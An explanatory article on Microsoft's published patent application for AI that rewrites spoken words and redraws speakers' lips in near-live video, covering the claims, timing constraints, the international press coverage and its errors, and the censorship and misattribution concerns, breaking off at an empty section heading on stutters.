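# Press reaction to Microsoft's patent application for altering speech in live broadcasts

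## What Microsoft applied for and how the system would work

On 29 October 2026 the United States Patent and Trademark Office published a Microsoft patent application for software that would change what people say in live video. The software would replace certain words in a speech and redraw the speaker's mouth to match, all within a few seconds. It would choose which words to change based partly on stored information about the viewer. Microsoft does not yet hold a patent on the idea and has not announced a product that would use it.

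### The application

The application, from here on "the filing", is titled *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality Presentations of Live Events* and has the publication number US 2026/0341309 A1. (Augmented reality, or AR, means computer-made images laid over a person's view of the real world, usually through glasses.) Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC, the subsidiary that holds Microsoft's patents, submitted it on 29 April 2025 and named David Callaghan and Dinesh Kumar as the inventors. Patentlyze's *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026), an article on a website that follows large technology companies' patent applications, came out the day after the filing was published. It reports that the filing has 20 claims and 11 drawings and that the examiner is Gelek W. Topgyal.

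The "A1" at the end of the publication number marks the first publication of a patent application. A patent granted later on the same filing would get a new number ending in "B2". The office keeps the case under serial number 19/193,093, which appears in a market-news blog post by Mark (2026), *Microsoft files patent for AI that can rewrite what people say*.

US patent applications start out confidential. The patent office normally publishes them 18 months after the earliest filing date, regardless of what the examiner thinks of the idea. Eighteen months after 29 April 2025 is 29 October 2026. An applicant can keep an application confidential for longer by certifying, when it files, that it will not seek a patent in countries that publish on a similar schedule.

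Publication also doesn't show whether Microsoft plans to make a product. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, and the owner doesn't have to build it. Companies have good reasons to file early and often, because the right generally goes to whoever files first and a published application can block rivals from patenting the same idea later. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* notes that patents do not always become products. It also mentions a Microsoft application from July for software that would rewrite a game's code according to how the player behaves, and several applications from Sony, and it takes these filings as a sign of strong interest in live AI editing. That seems fair if interest means only that the companies thought the ideas were worth trying to patent.

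### Claims and description

Two parts of Microsoft's patent application matter here, the description and the claims. In a patent application, the description explains the invention and lists possible uses, often far more than an applicant means to pursue. The claims, rather than the description, define the exclusive rights the applicant wants, and each claim is a numbered sentence. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim includes everything in another claim and adds a condition.

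Patentlyze quotes a passage from claim 1 of the application in which an AI agent chooses what to change by a set of rules "and based on a profile of a user". A product infringes a claim only if it does everything in the claim, so requiring a profile makes claim 1 narrower. A broadcaster that cleaned up one feed in the same way for its whole audience, without using profiles, would be doing much of what Microsoft describes but would fall outside claim 1 as Microsoft first worded it.

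Microsoft asked to own the uses listed in the application's claims. A use that appears only in the description is one that the inventors thought of, or that their lawyer thought prudent to mention.

### Where the case stands

On 29 July 2026, fifteen months after Microsoft filed the application, the examiner rejected its original claims. The claims did not become public until three months later, so the first news stories appeared after the rejection.

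Patentlyze calls the rejection routine and expects amendments to follow, as they usually do. At this stage an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, then writes to the applicant to assess the claims and give reasons. The most common reasons for rejection are that somebody had already disclosed the invention, or that a skilled person would have found it an obvious step from what was known. The applicant can argue back or narrow the claims. One common way to narrow them is to move a condition from a dependent claim into the independent claim above it.

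Two other Microsoft applications show how such cases can proceed, though two are too few to show how often first rejections happen. Prosecution Insights' *Generative Summarization Dialog-Based Information Retrieval System*, a page on a site that tracks patent examinations, covers an application that Microsoft filed on 10 April 2025, nineteen days before the broadcast-speech application. It too was rejected in the first round, for lack of novelty. The examiner has allowed 974 of 1,080 resolved cases, about 90%, so a first rejection does not mean the application will fail.

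The other case had gone further. Prosecution Insights' *Enhancement of Disrupted Video Streams* covers an application from March 2024 that had received its second rejection by April 2026, this time for obviousness. The rejection was labeled "final", but an applicant can still pay for another round of examination or appeal after a final rejection. That examiner also allows most cases, 354 out of 438. These figures cover all of each examiner's cases, and neither examiner is handling the speech-editing application, so they can't be used to estimate its chances.

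An applicant normally has three months to answer a rejection and can buy extensions up to a limit of six. Microsoft's three-month deadline was 29 October 2026, the day of publication, and its final deadline is 29 January 2027. Mark, writing on 22 November, described the application as still open to a response and reported no later step. If Microsoft does not reply by the final deadline, the office will treat the application as abandoned. If Microsoft wins a patent, it would normally expire in April 2045, twenty years after filing, and its claims may differ a good deal from those reporters read in autumn 2026.

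### From microphone to screen

The software in the filing ("the proposed system") would process speech in a series of steps. Nobody has reported a working version. The order of the steps comes from Patentlyze's account of the claims, while some of the practical requirements for each step follow from how speech and video work.

Cameras and microphones first capture the event. Picture and sound need a common clock, because every later step depends on knowing which frames belong to which word.

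An AI agent, which Patentlyze describes as software that makes decisions on its own, then scans the audio while the person is still talking. In practice, this means using speech recognition to turn the sound into text and note where each word starts and stops. If the agent transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", a later step may "correct" a sentence that was already right.

Next, the agent chooses which words to change, using parameters and a viewer profile. The parameters are rules about kinds of words, such as fillers, slang, mispronunciations or offensive terms. The profile stores facts about the viewer, including age, languages and location. For instance, a rule might allow the agent to soften swearing, and the viewer's age might determine whether it does. The agent or the generative system behind it also needs replacement words. Patentlyze reports that these can come from an internet search,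 and Mark adds that the software could compare the live speech with an existing script.

A generative AI system, which produces new text, sound or images, makes the replacement audio. The new word has to match the pitch, loudness and room echo of the surrounding speech, or listeners will notice the insertion. It also has to fit the time available, but few replacements last exactly as long as the original words, and a live feed leaves an editor very little room to adjust the timing.

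The system then generates new video frames in which the speaker's mouth fits the replacement words. Speakers close their lips for p, b and m and leave them open for most vowels, so a viewer who hears "bother" over the mouth shapes of "hassle" may well notice the mismatch. In a broadcast running at 50 frames a second, a word lasting half a second requires 25 new pictures of the speaker's mouth, each of which has to match the lighting and the angle of the head.

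The system also alters the sound and picture just before and after the edit. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Microsoft Patents an AI That Can Literally Put Words in People's Mouths*, quotes the filing's stated purpose as "smooth transitions". These matter most when the system removes a word without replacing it. Cutting an "um" from a recording makes the speaker's head jump visibly, because its position changes slightly between the last frame before the cut and the first frame after it. Blending the frames on either side would hide the jump.

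Finally, the viewer's screen shows the edited feed. Patentlyze lists AR glasses, phones, tablets and video cameras as devices that could run the system on their own chips, and Mark reports that it could also run in the cloud, on a company's servers. A phone can receive the original feed whole and edit it for one person just before playing it. A server would have to produce and send a separate version for each profile, or at least for each group of similar profiles, and the original would not have to reach the viewer. A camera would edit the feed before sending it anywhere, and would have no viewer's profile to consult unless someone supplied one.

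AR glasses are the hardest case to picture. They could show the delayed, edited feed to someone watching a distant event, but a wearer in the lecture hall would already hear the speaker directly, and a mouth redrawn several seconds late would not match the voice in the room. The glasses would have to block the speaker's live voice and face, or the wearer would notice the edit.

Parts of this chain are already common, though none of the existing tools described here makes a speaker appear to say a different word. Microsoft's Teams meeting software uses AI to cancel echo, suppress background noise and, if the user turns them on, produce live captions, including translated ones. Mark reports that the filing also covers switching camera angles to draw attention away from the speaker. Streaming Media's *The State of AI In Live Streaming* describes Pixellot systems that follow the action at an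 event with an array of cameras and switch between views automatically.

### What a few seconds make possible

Microsoft describes the system's speed as "near-real-time", which in the filing means within a few seconds, for example roughly 1 to 10. The design depends on this delay because a program cannot replace a word until it has received the whole word, and a single frame lasts only 20 milliseconds, less time than it takes to say one consonant.

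Fora Soft sorts the features of live video by how much delay they allow. Tracking a moving subject and drawing graphics into the scene have to happen within a frame, while captions, translation and dubbing can take a second or a few. The proposed system belongs in the same group as captions and dubbing. At 50 frames a second, a one-second delay holds 50 frames between the camera and the viewer, and a ten-second delay holds 500. The system can change any of these frames before it reaches the screen.

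The length of the queue determines what kind of editing is possible. With one second, the agent could perhaps handle a single short word, with almost no context to judge it by. With four or five, it can often wait for the end of the sentence before judging whether "sick" meant ill or excellent. Ten seconds would allow time to search the internet and compare the speech with the results, but hardly enough for careful fact-checking. A person needs longer to check a disputed figure, and an automated search would have to rely on the first source it found.

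Removing material also shortens the delay. Mark reports that the software could take out long pauses. If the feed runs four seconds behind the speaker and the software cuts a two-second pause, the feed is then only two seconds behind. A second such cut would bring it level with the live event, leaving the system no time to edit. To rebuild the delay, the system would have to stretch a later pause, slow the speech slightly or show some other view.

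Patentlyze lists meetings among the occasions where the software might help, though it would suit a colleague who only follows along much better than one who has to reply. A delay of four seconds is harmless in a lecture or a concert, where the audience only listens, but four seconds of silence after every remark in a meeting would make conversation close to impossible.

### One sentence, timed

An invented example, with no details taken from Microsoft, shows how tight the schedule is. At a town meeting, an official says, "We're, um, gonna open the new bridge in March." The video runs at 50 frames a second with a four-second delay. The parameters let the agent remove fillers and write out slang. One viewer's profile lists English as a second language, so the agent replaces "gonna" with "going to" for that viewer.

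| Step | What happens | Seconds after the official starts to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Camera and microphone record the sentence. "We're" ends at 0.3, "um" and its pause at 0.9, "gonna" at 1.2 and "March" at 3.0 | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| Scanning | The agent turns the sound into text, 0.2 seconds behind the speaker | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Choice of words | The agent marks "um" for removal and "gonna" for replacement | 3.2 to 3.4 |
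| Replacement audio | The generative system makes half a second of speech, "going to" | 3.4 to 3.7 |
| Lip redrawing | The generative system makes 25 frames to go with it | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| Smoothing | The generative system reworks five frames, and their sound, on each side of the edit | 4.0 to 4.1 |
| Display | The viewer sees and hears "We're going to open the new bridge in March" | 4.0 to 6.6 |

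The sentence starts to play before the edit is ready. This causes no problem here because the unaltered opening of "We're" plays first. The first altered frame is due at 4.2 seconds, and the system finishes the edit a tenth of a second earlier.

With a one-second delay, the same equipment would be too slow. The first reworked frame would be due at 1.2 seconds, but the agent would not have the text of "um" until 1.1 seconds, and the remaining steps take 0.9 seconds. The frame would be ready only at 2.0 seconds, so the viewer would hear the "um."

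The edited sentence is also shorter, at 2.6 seconds instead of 3.0. Dropping "um" and its pause saves 0.6 seconds, but "going to" takes 0.2 seconds longer than "gonna". The system can fill the difference by holding the pause after "March" for another 20 frames, with the official's mouth closed. If it doesn't, the feed moves 0.4 seconds closer to the live event, and ten such sentences would use up the entire delay.

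For a second viewer whose profile lists English as a first language, the system might remove the "um" and keep the "gonna". It could reuse the capture and scanning, but it would have to repeat the choice of what to alter, and every later step, for that viewer.

### Translation and summary videos

A separate independent claim covers translation. According to Patentlyze, the system would replace words in a language missing from the viewer profile with translated words and redraw the video, including the speaker's lips, to match. The claim could apply to a whole speech or to a few words. For example, if an English speaker used a French phrase and the profile listed only English, the software would need to change only that phrase.

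Translating a whole speech takes more work than cleaning up slang. Live translation software commonly recognises the speech, translates the text and synthesises a new voice track. This claim adds a fourth stage, altering the picture. In the bridge sentence, the system altered 35 frames and could catch up during the rest. In a translated speech, it would need to redraw nearly every frame that shows a moving mouth.

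Word order is another problem. In the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gestern nicht gelesen" (I did not read the book yesterday), both the "not" and the verb "read" come at the end. Software that started to speak English after the first three words would have to guess the rest, and might guess the opposite of what the speaker meant. It therefore has to wait, and a long German sentence can use up most of ten seconds. A speech that runs longer in translation also falls steadily behind the original unless the synthetic voice speeds up.

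TechSpot notes that YouTube already offers AI audio translation and sees the matching lip movements as the new part of Microsoft's claim. Translated captions leave the speaker's sound and picture unchanged. Dubbing replaces the sound, but viewers can usually tell because the speaker's mouth still moves in the original language. Microsoft's proposal would remove that clue by redrawing the lips. This would also make a foreign lecture easier to follow, which is the most clearly useful part of the filing.

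Mark reports another tool, which would work after the event. It would take a recorded speech or presentation, identify the main points and write a shorter script. It would then use samples of the speaker's face and voice to generate new audio and video in which the speaker appears to deliver that script.

A summary of this kind is made after the event, so the limit of 1 to 10 seconds no longer applies, and the software could spend an hour on each minute of video if necessary. A live edit keeps most of the original recording and alters parts of it, whereas the summary shows a performance the speaker never gave, even if they made every point in the script. The software might turn an hour's lecture into three minutes of fluent speech, and it would decide which points were the main ones.

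It is less clear how much of this Microsoft has asked to own. Mark describes the summary tool as part of the application but does not tie it to a numbered claim, and the two independent claims that Patentlyze describes cover word replacement and translation. If the tool appears only in the description, a patent granted on this filing would not stop other companies from building one.

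## How the news spread and what changed in the retelling

Patentlyze posted its article shortly after 3 a.m. New York time on 30 October, the night after the patent office published the filing. Over the next three weeks the story spread to China, Morocco, Ukraine and Bangladesh. Most of the reports trace back to that article, either directly or through the technology news site Futurism.

### From Patentlyze to the rest of the world

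Patentlyze, whose profile on the blogging platform Hashnode dates from May 2026, describes itself there as an editorial publication that reads every newly published patent from Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other large technology companies and explains each one in plain English. The patent office publishes thousands of applications every week, in language that few reporters have time to work through, so a site that picks out the odd ones has a ready audience, and reporters tend to learn of a filing through Patentlyze's headline.

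Futurism reported the news next, on Sunday 1 November. Harrison Dupré credited Patentlyze with finding the application, but also linked to the patent office's copy and quoted examples that Patentlyze had not used, such as "bite the bullet".

The story appeared in Chinese less than fourteen hours later. *直播不再真实？* (2026; roughly, "Live Streams No Longer Real?") is a report by Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times newspaper, carried on the Sina portal. It relies on Futurism and credits Patentlyze with the discovery.

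On 4 November the Moroccan newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune ran a short piece in English, *Microsoft's new AI patent could put words in your mouth. Literally* (El Khyat, 2026), which weighed the uses of the idea against its risks and named no source. Its title is close to Futurism's, and closer still to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's AI Patent Could Put Words in Your Mouth Mid-Sentence* (2026), which appeared in Britain the next day. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, since the joke is obvious and three newsrooms could have made it separately.

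The Ukrainian reports, also from 5 November, are easier to trace. InternetUA's *Microsoft запатентувала штучний інтелект, який зможе змінювати промову людей* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Microsoft запатентувала ШІ, який зможе змінювати промову людей безпосередньо під час трансляції* are nearly the same text. Both credit zn.ua, the site of the Ukrainian publication Dzerkalo Tyzhnia, and name Patentlyze as the site that noticed the application, so their readers got Patentlyze's account at third hand. Whole passages follow Patentlyze's article point by point, and InternetUA keeps Patentlyze's bracketed explanation of what an AI agent is.

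Two more reports followed on 7 November. TechSpot based its report on Patentlyze, and the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 condensed Futurism's report into a few paragraphs in *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* (2026). The latest piece, Mark's blog post of 22 November, links to the filing's text on Justia, a free legal database, and to articles on the technology sites TechPowerUp and Tbreak.

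At least six of the nine reports that came after Patentlyze's name it as the finder. The table compares the main ones.

| Report | Source relied on | "Patented" or "applied for" | Main worry | Benefits mentioned | Does it tell readers there is no product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patentlyze, 30 October | The filing | "Files Patent" in the headline, "patent application" in the text | Trust in what a speaker appears to say | Fewer "ums", translation | Only by implication ("if this ever worked well") |
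| Harrison Dupré, 1 November | Patentlyze and the filing | "Patents" in the headline, "just filed a patent" in the text | Abuse, and filters that alter reality for each viewer | Translation, removing fillers and stutters | Calls the system "an AI product" |
| Sina, 2 November | Futurism | "AI patent" in the headline, "applied" in the text | Deepfakes and personal information bubbles | Translation, removing fillers, stutters and slips | Yes, it separates an application from a product launch |
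| El Khyat, 4 November | None named | "Patent" in the headline, "patent application" in the text | Whether audiences can tell that a video is authentic | Translated lectures, cleaner presentations | Yes, at some length |
| InternetUA and Finance.ua, 5 November | zn.ua and Patentlyze | "Patented" in the headline, "applied" in the text | Deepfakes that are hard to detect | Translation, removing fillers | Only by implication ("if the technology is introduced") |
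| TechSpot, 7 November | Patentlyze | "Patent filing" in the headline, "latest patent" in the text | Hidden edits, misinformation and fraud | Translation, cleaning up speech, fact-checking | Notes that patents do not always become products |
| bdnews24, 7 November | Futurism | "Filed a patent" | Personal information bubbles | Translation, customised viewing | No |
| Mark, 22 November | The filing, TechPowerUp and Tbreak | "Files patent" in the headline, "not a granted patent" in the text | Speakers shown saying words they never said | Lists the uses without calling them benefits | Reports that Microsoft has announced no release plans |

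### An application becomes a patent, and sometimes a product

The most common mistake is in headlines that describe the application as a patent. Futurism's headline uses "patents", and the two Ukrainian headlines use *запатентувала* ("patented"), although the opening sentence under each correctly states that Microsoft applied for a patent. Finance.ua repeats the mistake in its photo caption. People who follow patents professionally often use "patent" as shorthand for an application, as Patentlyze does when describing its own work, and are unlikely to be misled. But a newcomer could easily conclude that Microsoft already owned the rights and that an examiner had found the idea new.

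The examiner had rejected the claims in July. Patentlyze reported the rejection in its first article, both in the text and in a status line near the top. The reports by Sina, El Khyat, InternetUA, Finance.ua, TechSpot and bdnews24 left it out. Mark, a blogger, mentioned it three weeks later. First rejections are routine, and leaving this one out of a short news item is forgivable. But it was the only official decision anyone outside Microsoft had made on the application, and the word "patented" wrongly implied that the patent had been granted.

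Futurism also opened by saying that Microsoft had "just filed" its application, though the company had filed it eighteen months earlier. The mistake carried over into Sina's Chinese report, which says Microsoft applied *近日*, "in recent days". Eighteen months is a long time in this field. A new application might reflect Microsoft's current plans, but this one records what two inventors thought worth protecting in the spring of 2025, and Microsoft may have lost interest since.

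InternetUA and Finance.ua give the date of publication as 30 October, a day late. The error probably comes from Patentlyze's page, which prints "Published Oct 29, 2026" for the filing and, a couple of lines below, "Updated Oct 30, 2026" for its own article. The mistake is harmless, but since both sites make it and credit the same publication, they probably copied it from there.

A second shared mistake changes the meaning more. Patentlyze suggested that viewers might one day watch "a live lecture, a concert or a meeting" in another language. In both Ukrainian versions, "meeting" became *мітинги*, apparently because the words look alike, but *мітинги* means public rallies, usually political ones. As a result, Ukrainian readers were told that software able to alter a speaker's words might help them watch political rallies.

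Some reports also made the system sound closer to release than it was. Harrison Dupré wrote of a patent "for an AI product", although the rest of the article keeps mostly to "would" and "could". bdnews24 went further, writing in its subheading that "viewers could soon filter out stutters" and regional slang. Nothing in the filing supports "soon". Patentlyze had noted the lack of a launch date or working version, but bdnews24 left this out. El Khyat handled this best, writing that the application is not an announced product, that nobody has confirmed a working commercial version, and that such applications do not guarantee that a product will reach the market.

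Retellings also turned the saved original, the unaltered recording that the filing calls "ground truth", from a condition in one claim into a general safeguard. Patentlyze mentioned as a weakness that only one dependent claim involves keeping the original. Sina's Chinese version says that the application proposes the recording to deal with the risk of tampering, and that the device "will" store it. In Bangladesh, bdnews24 described it as "an official record of the original content", meant to address misuse and confusion. Since Sina and bdnews24 both summarise Futurism, the change may have begun there.

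TechSpot changed the same detail in a different way, reporting that the translation tool keeps the original recording while the word-replacement tool does not. Patentlyze mentions the recording in its paragraph on translation but does not tie it to the translation claim. Even if the dependent claim about the recording builds on the translation claim, the independent claim would still cover a translator that did not keep the original recording.

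The same article contains a sentence that could be mistaken for a company statement: "Microsoft says its latest patent is only for cleaning up and translating broadcasts." TechSpot quotes no spokesperson, so this is presumably a paraphrase of the application. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's description, a few lines later, of a system that could censor profanity and replace words based on an internet search.

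### Alarm, balance and description

Futurism briefly took the most alarming tone. Its first version ran the line "There's simply no way something like this wouldn't get abused almost immediately" under the headline. Within about two days, the site had replaced it with "Talk about a new kind of filter". The article itself was always more cautious. It suggests that the proposed system "may represent" a new kind of filtering tool, lists translation among the uses, and notes that dubbing is not new.

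Whether or not people misuse such tools, the original line has a weakness as a prediction. Abuse "almost immediately" needs a starting point, and a patent application isn't one, because somebody would first have to build the system and release it. It is much easier to defend the claim that people would soon abuse a working version if they could get one. Futurism may have thought so too, or may simply have preferred the joke.

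El Khyat took nearly the opposite approach. The Moroccan article begins with a speaker whose voice and lips seem natalthough some of the words are not the speaker's own, then covers practical uses before returning to the danger. One example, well suited to its readers, is an online lecture given in English in which the lecturer appears to speak fluent French or Arabic. The article warns more generally that people have long treated video as strong evidence of what somebody said and may have to stop. It doesn't mention viewer profiles, so it is really about lip-synced editing of any kind and has no reason to discuss privacy or different versions for different people.

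IBTimes UK led with those two subjects. It warned in its subheading that different viewers could receive different versions of the same speech, and wrote in its summary of "chilling questions about privacy, censorship and trust". The two outlets published on consecutive days about the same document, but gave readers quite different things to fear. Much of the difference came from which parts of the proposed system each chose to describe.

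Nearly all of InternetUA's article neutrally describes the removal of fillers, the translation, the generative system's two jobs and the delay of one to ten seconds. Only the last paragraph discusses misuse, and its final sentence warns that people with selfish motives could make deepfakes that are hard to tell from real video. Patentlyze gave a milder warning that the "catch" was trust, because the tool can change what a speaker appears to say. The word "deepfake" seems to have been added when the story was retold in Ukraine. The word is partly fair, since it means altered video of a real person saying something they did not say.

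The viewer's role also changed in the retelling. Patentlyze wrote that the software removes "words you would rather not hear" using "a profile you set up", which puts the viewer in control. The passage of claim 1 that it quotes mentions only "a profile of a user", with no indication of who fills it in. InternetUA also presented the viewer as in control, while IBTimes UK's subheading said the system "could change what people hear", which makes the viewer a passive recipient. Neither version is a misquotation. The viewer or someone else could control the profile, and much of the disagreement over whether the idea is a convenience or a threat depends on who does.

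### Games, photographs and an older censor

TechSpot is the only one of these outlets to discuss the application alongside other companies' work. It describes Microsoft's plan for games that rewrite their own code, as well as several Sony applications. One group of these would use AI to predict a game's next frames and the player's next button press, so that the game responds faster. Another would let AI control the pace of game time and the difficulty, or take over for a player who briefly leaves an online session.

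Like the speech-editing system, these use AI to change what a user experiences while it is happening, but the comparison is of limited help beyond that. A game has no original speaker whose words somebody could misrepresent, and a player who lets software adjust the difficulty has not been deceived. Sony's prediction tools also aim to remove delay, while Microsoft's design cannot work without it. TechSpot dates the run of applications to "the past year", although the one it is reporting on was already eighteen months old. The list is therefore little evidence of whether other companies want to edit what people say.

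Patentlyze instead lists the application as the sixth from Microsoft on its "AI photo editing race" watchlist. That seems a better fit, because photo editing also changes a record of real people.

In October 2008, The Register's *MS to ban freedom of speech?* covered what it described as a Microsoft patent application for the "automatic censorship of audio data for broadcast". The software would filter "undesired words or phrases" out of sound, either live or in batches. Although the headline referred to a ban on free speech, the article was mostly playful. The Register noted that Microsoft had named no product and guessed at Xbox Live, the company's online gaming service, where players' swearing would be the obvious target.

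The coverage clearly resembles that of 2026, even in having a headline that claimed more than the article beneath it supported. The newer worries should not be dismissed because of this resemblance. The 2008 application concerned only sound and would have left the speaker's lips unchanged, whereas the new proposal would redraw them.

### Microsoft's silence, and everyone else's

Harrison Dupré asked Microsoft for comment, and the company "didn't immediately respond". The article appeared on a Sunday, so a slow reply means little. Sina reported the next day that Microsoft had still made no public comment. None of the later articles by El Khyat, InternetUA, Finance.ua, TechSpot, bdnews24 and Mark includes a statement from the company, and Mark's came out three weeks after Futurism's request. Large companies often decline to discuss pending applications, so the silence is not an admission, but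 it leaves some questions open, such as whether anyone at Microsoft is still working on the idea.

Those six articles also quote no outside expert, broadcaster or civil rights group. Neither does the Chinese article, though its wording could suggest otherwise. It calls the application "quite controversial", says it has set off an industry discussion about deepfakes, and attributes one worry to "the outside world". But the only critic it names is Futurism, whose article had appeared the day before, less than fourteen hours earlier, so it presents a journalist's concern as the industry's. bdnews24, which also summarised Futurism, was more careful and attributed the worry about information bubbles to Futurism by name. Neither summary names an expert, so Futurism probably didn't quote one.

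The press reaction contains fewer independent judgements than the number of outlets and languages suggests. Perhaps half a dozen writers looked at the application, or at a summary of it, and thought of ways it could go wrong. Several others repeated their concerns. For example, Sina and bdnews24 both relay Futurism's concern about information bubbles, but the repetition doesn't make it better supported. These reports also show little sign of a wider public outcry. TechSpot's article showed 14 comments and 451 likes and shares.

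None of this makes the worries wrong. Software that changes a speaker's words and redraws the mouth to match could clearly help a liar, and that argument depends on what the proposed system would do, whoever makes it. But the articles needed outside voices on points that a reporter can't settle by reading the application. A broadcaster could have said whether it would ever let a third party alter its feed separately for each viewer. Harrison Dupré lists erasing stutters and speech impediments among the possible uses, apparently as one of the milder ones, but none of the articles that repeat the idea asked anyone who stutters.

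## Choosing which words to replace, and the charge of censorship

Microsoft's filing covers harmless words such as "um" and more contentious categories such as "offensive" words. Harrison Dupré quotes much of the list, which includes "coined terms", colloquial terms such as "y'all" and "bite the bullet", stutters, words that a speaker mumbles, mispronounces, misuses or misspeaks, and "offensive words, insensitive words, or inappropriate words". Mark also mentions "gonna" and "ain't", and Patentlyze mentions background noise.

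The passage of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes covers "one or more spoken words" that the software picks out using the parameters and a viewer profile. It doesn't specify what kinds of words these are, so it is broad enough to include a politician's name. A patent with that wording would not give Microsoft permission to use the software on anyone's speech, because other laws govern that.

### How much meaning a change removes

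The table orders the list roughly by how much meaning a change can remove, with invented examples. The last row comes from the fact-checking that some reports mention.

| Kind of words | Before | After | What the viewer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | "I was, um, at home" | "I was at home" | A hesitation |
| Stutter | "M-m-my name is Sam" | "My name is Sam" | How the speaker talks |
| Mispronunciation | "nucular power" | "nuclear power" | A habit or an accent |
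| Slang or regional word | "Are y'all coming?" | "Are you coming?" | Where the speaker is from, and whether the question is for one person or several |
| Coined term | "the site's enshittification" | "the site's decline" | The speaker's own idea |
| Misspoken word | "The bridge opens on Tuesday" | "The bridge opens on Thursday" | The slip, and the right date if the software guesses wrongly |
| Offensive or inappropriate word | "They are liars" | "They are mistaken" | An accusation |
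| Factual claim | "Unemployment is 4%" | "Unemployment is 4.3%" | What the speaker asserted, and that it was wrong |

Even fillers carry some information. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree found in *Using uh and um in Spontaneous Speaking* (2002) that speakers tend to say "uh" before a short delay and "um" before a longer one. Students would lose little if software cut both from a lecture on soil, but when a witness at a hearing says "I was, um, at home", the hesitation may be what viewers most need to hear. Background noise seems even less important than fillers, but it can include a crowd booing the speaker.

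Coined terms are an odd thing to want to remove, because people usually coin a word when existing ones don't express what they mean. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse as their owners exploit first the users and then the business customers. Replacing it with "decline" would lose the idea that the owners are responsible. A filter could flag the word as both coined and offensive.

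Offensive language is the hardest category to define. Stollznow's *On the Offensive* gives examples such as "You people" and "You look good for your age", and says it is often hard to work out exactly why such remarks offend. None of their words would appear on a list of swear words. To replace such remarks, the software would have to assess the whole sentence and who was speaking to whom, and then write a different sentence.

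It is just as easy to replace a word that should be left alone. One of the strongest swear words in English can be almost affectionate in parts of Scotland and Australia. "Liar" is an ordinary word in most places, but members of Britain's House of Commons may not use it of one another. And if a candidate uses a racial slur at a rally, voters have a good reason to know about it.

Transcription errors would make this worse. Automatic transcription of children's videos has turned "crab" into "crap" and "brave" into "rape", and a filter for offensive words would then replace the harmless word that the speaker actually said.

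### Replacing a claim with a search result

Some internet searches for replacement words would be unremarkable, such as one to find a plain equivalent for "bite the bullet" or check how to pronounce a guest's name. Mark describes a more ambitious use, in which the system corrects errors and updates information to match what it identifies as the latest understanding of a subject. Patentlyze and TechSpot both call this kind of use instant fact-checking.

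Suppose a minister says in a live interview that unemployment is 4%, when the latest official figure is 4.3%. If the broadcaster bleeped the number, viewers would know something was missing. If it showed the official figure in a caption, they would learn both what the minister claimed and that the claim was wrong. If the software replaced the number in the minister's own voice, they would learn the right figure but believe the minister had said it.

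If the interviewer's next question is "Where did you get 4% from?", the exchange makes no sense to anyone watching the edited version. The software would have to change the question and then the minister's answer, which would amount to writing the interview.

Muting a swear word rarely makes viewers think the speaker said something else. When a broadcast mutes a player swearing at a referee, viewers still understand that the player was angry. Replacing a fact attributes a new statement to the speaker, which listeners may quote, praise or attack. "Misquotation" describes this better than "censorship", which usually means suppressing speech.

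Whether a speaker would mind being corrected depends on the error. Somebody who said "Tuesday" and meant "Thursday" would probably be grateful. Somebody who had just lied might be too, because the correction would hide the lie from the audience. A speaker who disagreed with the correction would have the strongest complaint, and software that compares speech with search results can't easily distinguish an error from a disagreement.

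Software that checked speech against published sources would also tend to favour the accepted view. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to argue that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Most specialists at the time blamed acid and stress, so software that checked one of their early talks against the medical literature could have changed "bacteria" to "stress".

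### Who sets the parameters

IBTimes UK listed censorship among the worries the application raises. Censorship ordinarily means that someone with power over what others may say or hear suppresses part of it, so whether the word fits the proposed system depends largely on who sets the parameters.

The quoted part of claim 1 doesn't specify who chooses the words to replace. It doesn't mention parents, platforms, broadcasters or governments, but its wording doesn't exclude them.

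If viewers set up their own profiles in the finished software, as Patentlyze describes, the charge of censorship would be weak, because people who filter their own viewing are not censoring anyone. People already mute commentators and skip scenes, and freedom of speech does not include a right to any particular listener.

Letting viewers choose the filter would not remove the charge of censorship, because someone at the software company would still have to decide which words count as "insensitive". For swearing, the company could show viewers its list of words and let them edit it. That wouldn't work for remarks like "You look good for your age", where the offence depends on the whole sentence.

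A parent who filters a small child's viewing is using ordinary parental authority, and the profile can include age. Filtering an election debate for a sixteen-year-old, who is old enough to vote in Austria, is harder to defend, especially if the teenager doesn't know the filter is on.

A platform would set the defaults, and many people never change them. In a May notice about Teams, its meeting software, Microsoft (2026) announced that the profanity filter for live captions would be off by default, instead of on, for new users who had not chosen a setting. Under the old default, a deaf participant who had not changed the setting could read a milder version of a remark that colleagues heard in full. Microsoft said the change would make captions more accurate, which supports accessibility and fits regional rules, including those of the EU. Users can still turn the filter on. The notice concerns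 text, and a different team may well have written it, but its reasoning counts against filtering live speech unless the viewer has asked for it.

Broadcasters have edited live speech for decades. Simpson (2008), in *Microsoft Gets Patent for Patently Offensive Audio Content*, described how broadcasters commonly delay a live event by a few seconds so that a person can listen for objectionable language. How strict that person is depends on the audience and the event. Trend Hunter's *Censoring in Real-Time* puts the delay at seven seconds and mentions another use, cutting the gory parts of a car chase.

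Live television does not normally reach the viewer untouched. But when a station bleeps a word, the audience can hear the bleep and often guess the word, whereas a replacement in the speaker's own voice would give no sign of the change.

The charge of censorship is most serious where a government writes the rules. US regulations forbid indecent material on broadcast radio and television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., so a station that uses a delay is partly protecting itself from fines. Britain went further from 1988 to 1994, when the government barred broadcasters from airing the voices of people who spoke for eleven Irish republican and loyalist organisations, including the political party Sinn Féin. Broadcasters got round the ban by hiring actors to speak the words of those affected, such as Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams.

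Software like Microsoft's could do the reverse and put approved words into Adams's own voice. To impose this on everyone, a government would need to control the platforms or the devices. A government with that much control can already cut the broadcast, although a cut is at least noticeable.

### Stutters and regional speech

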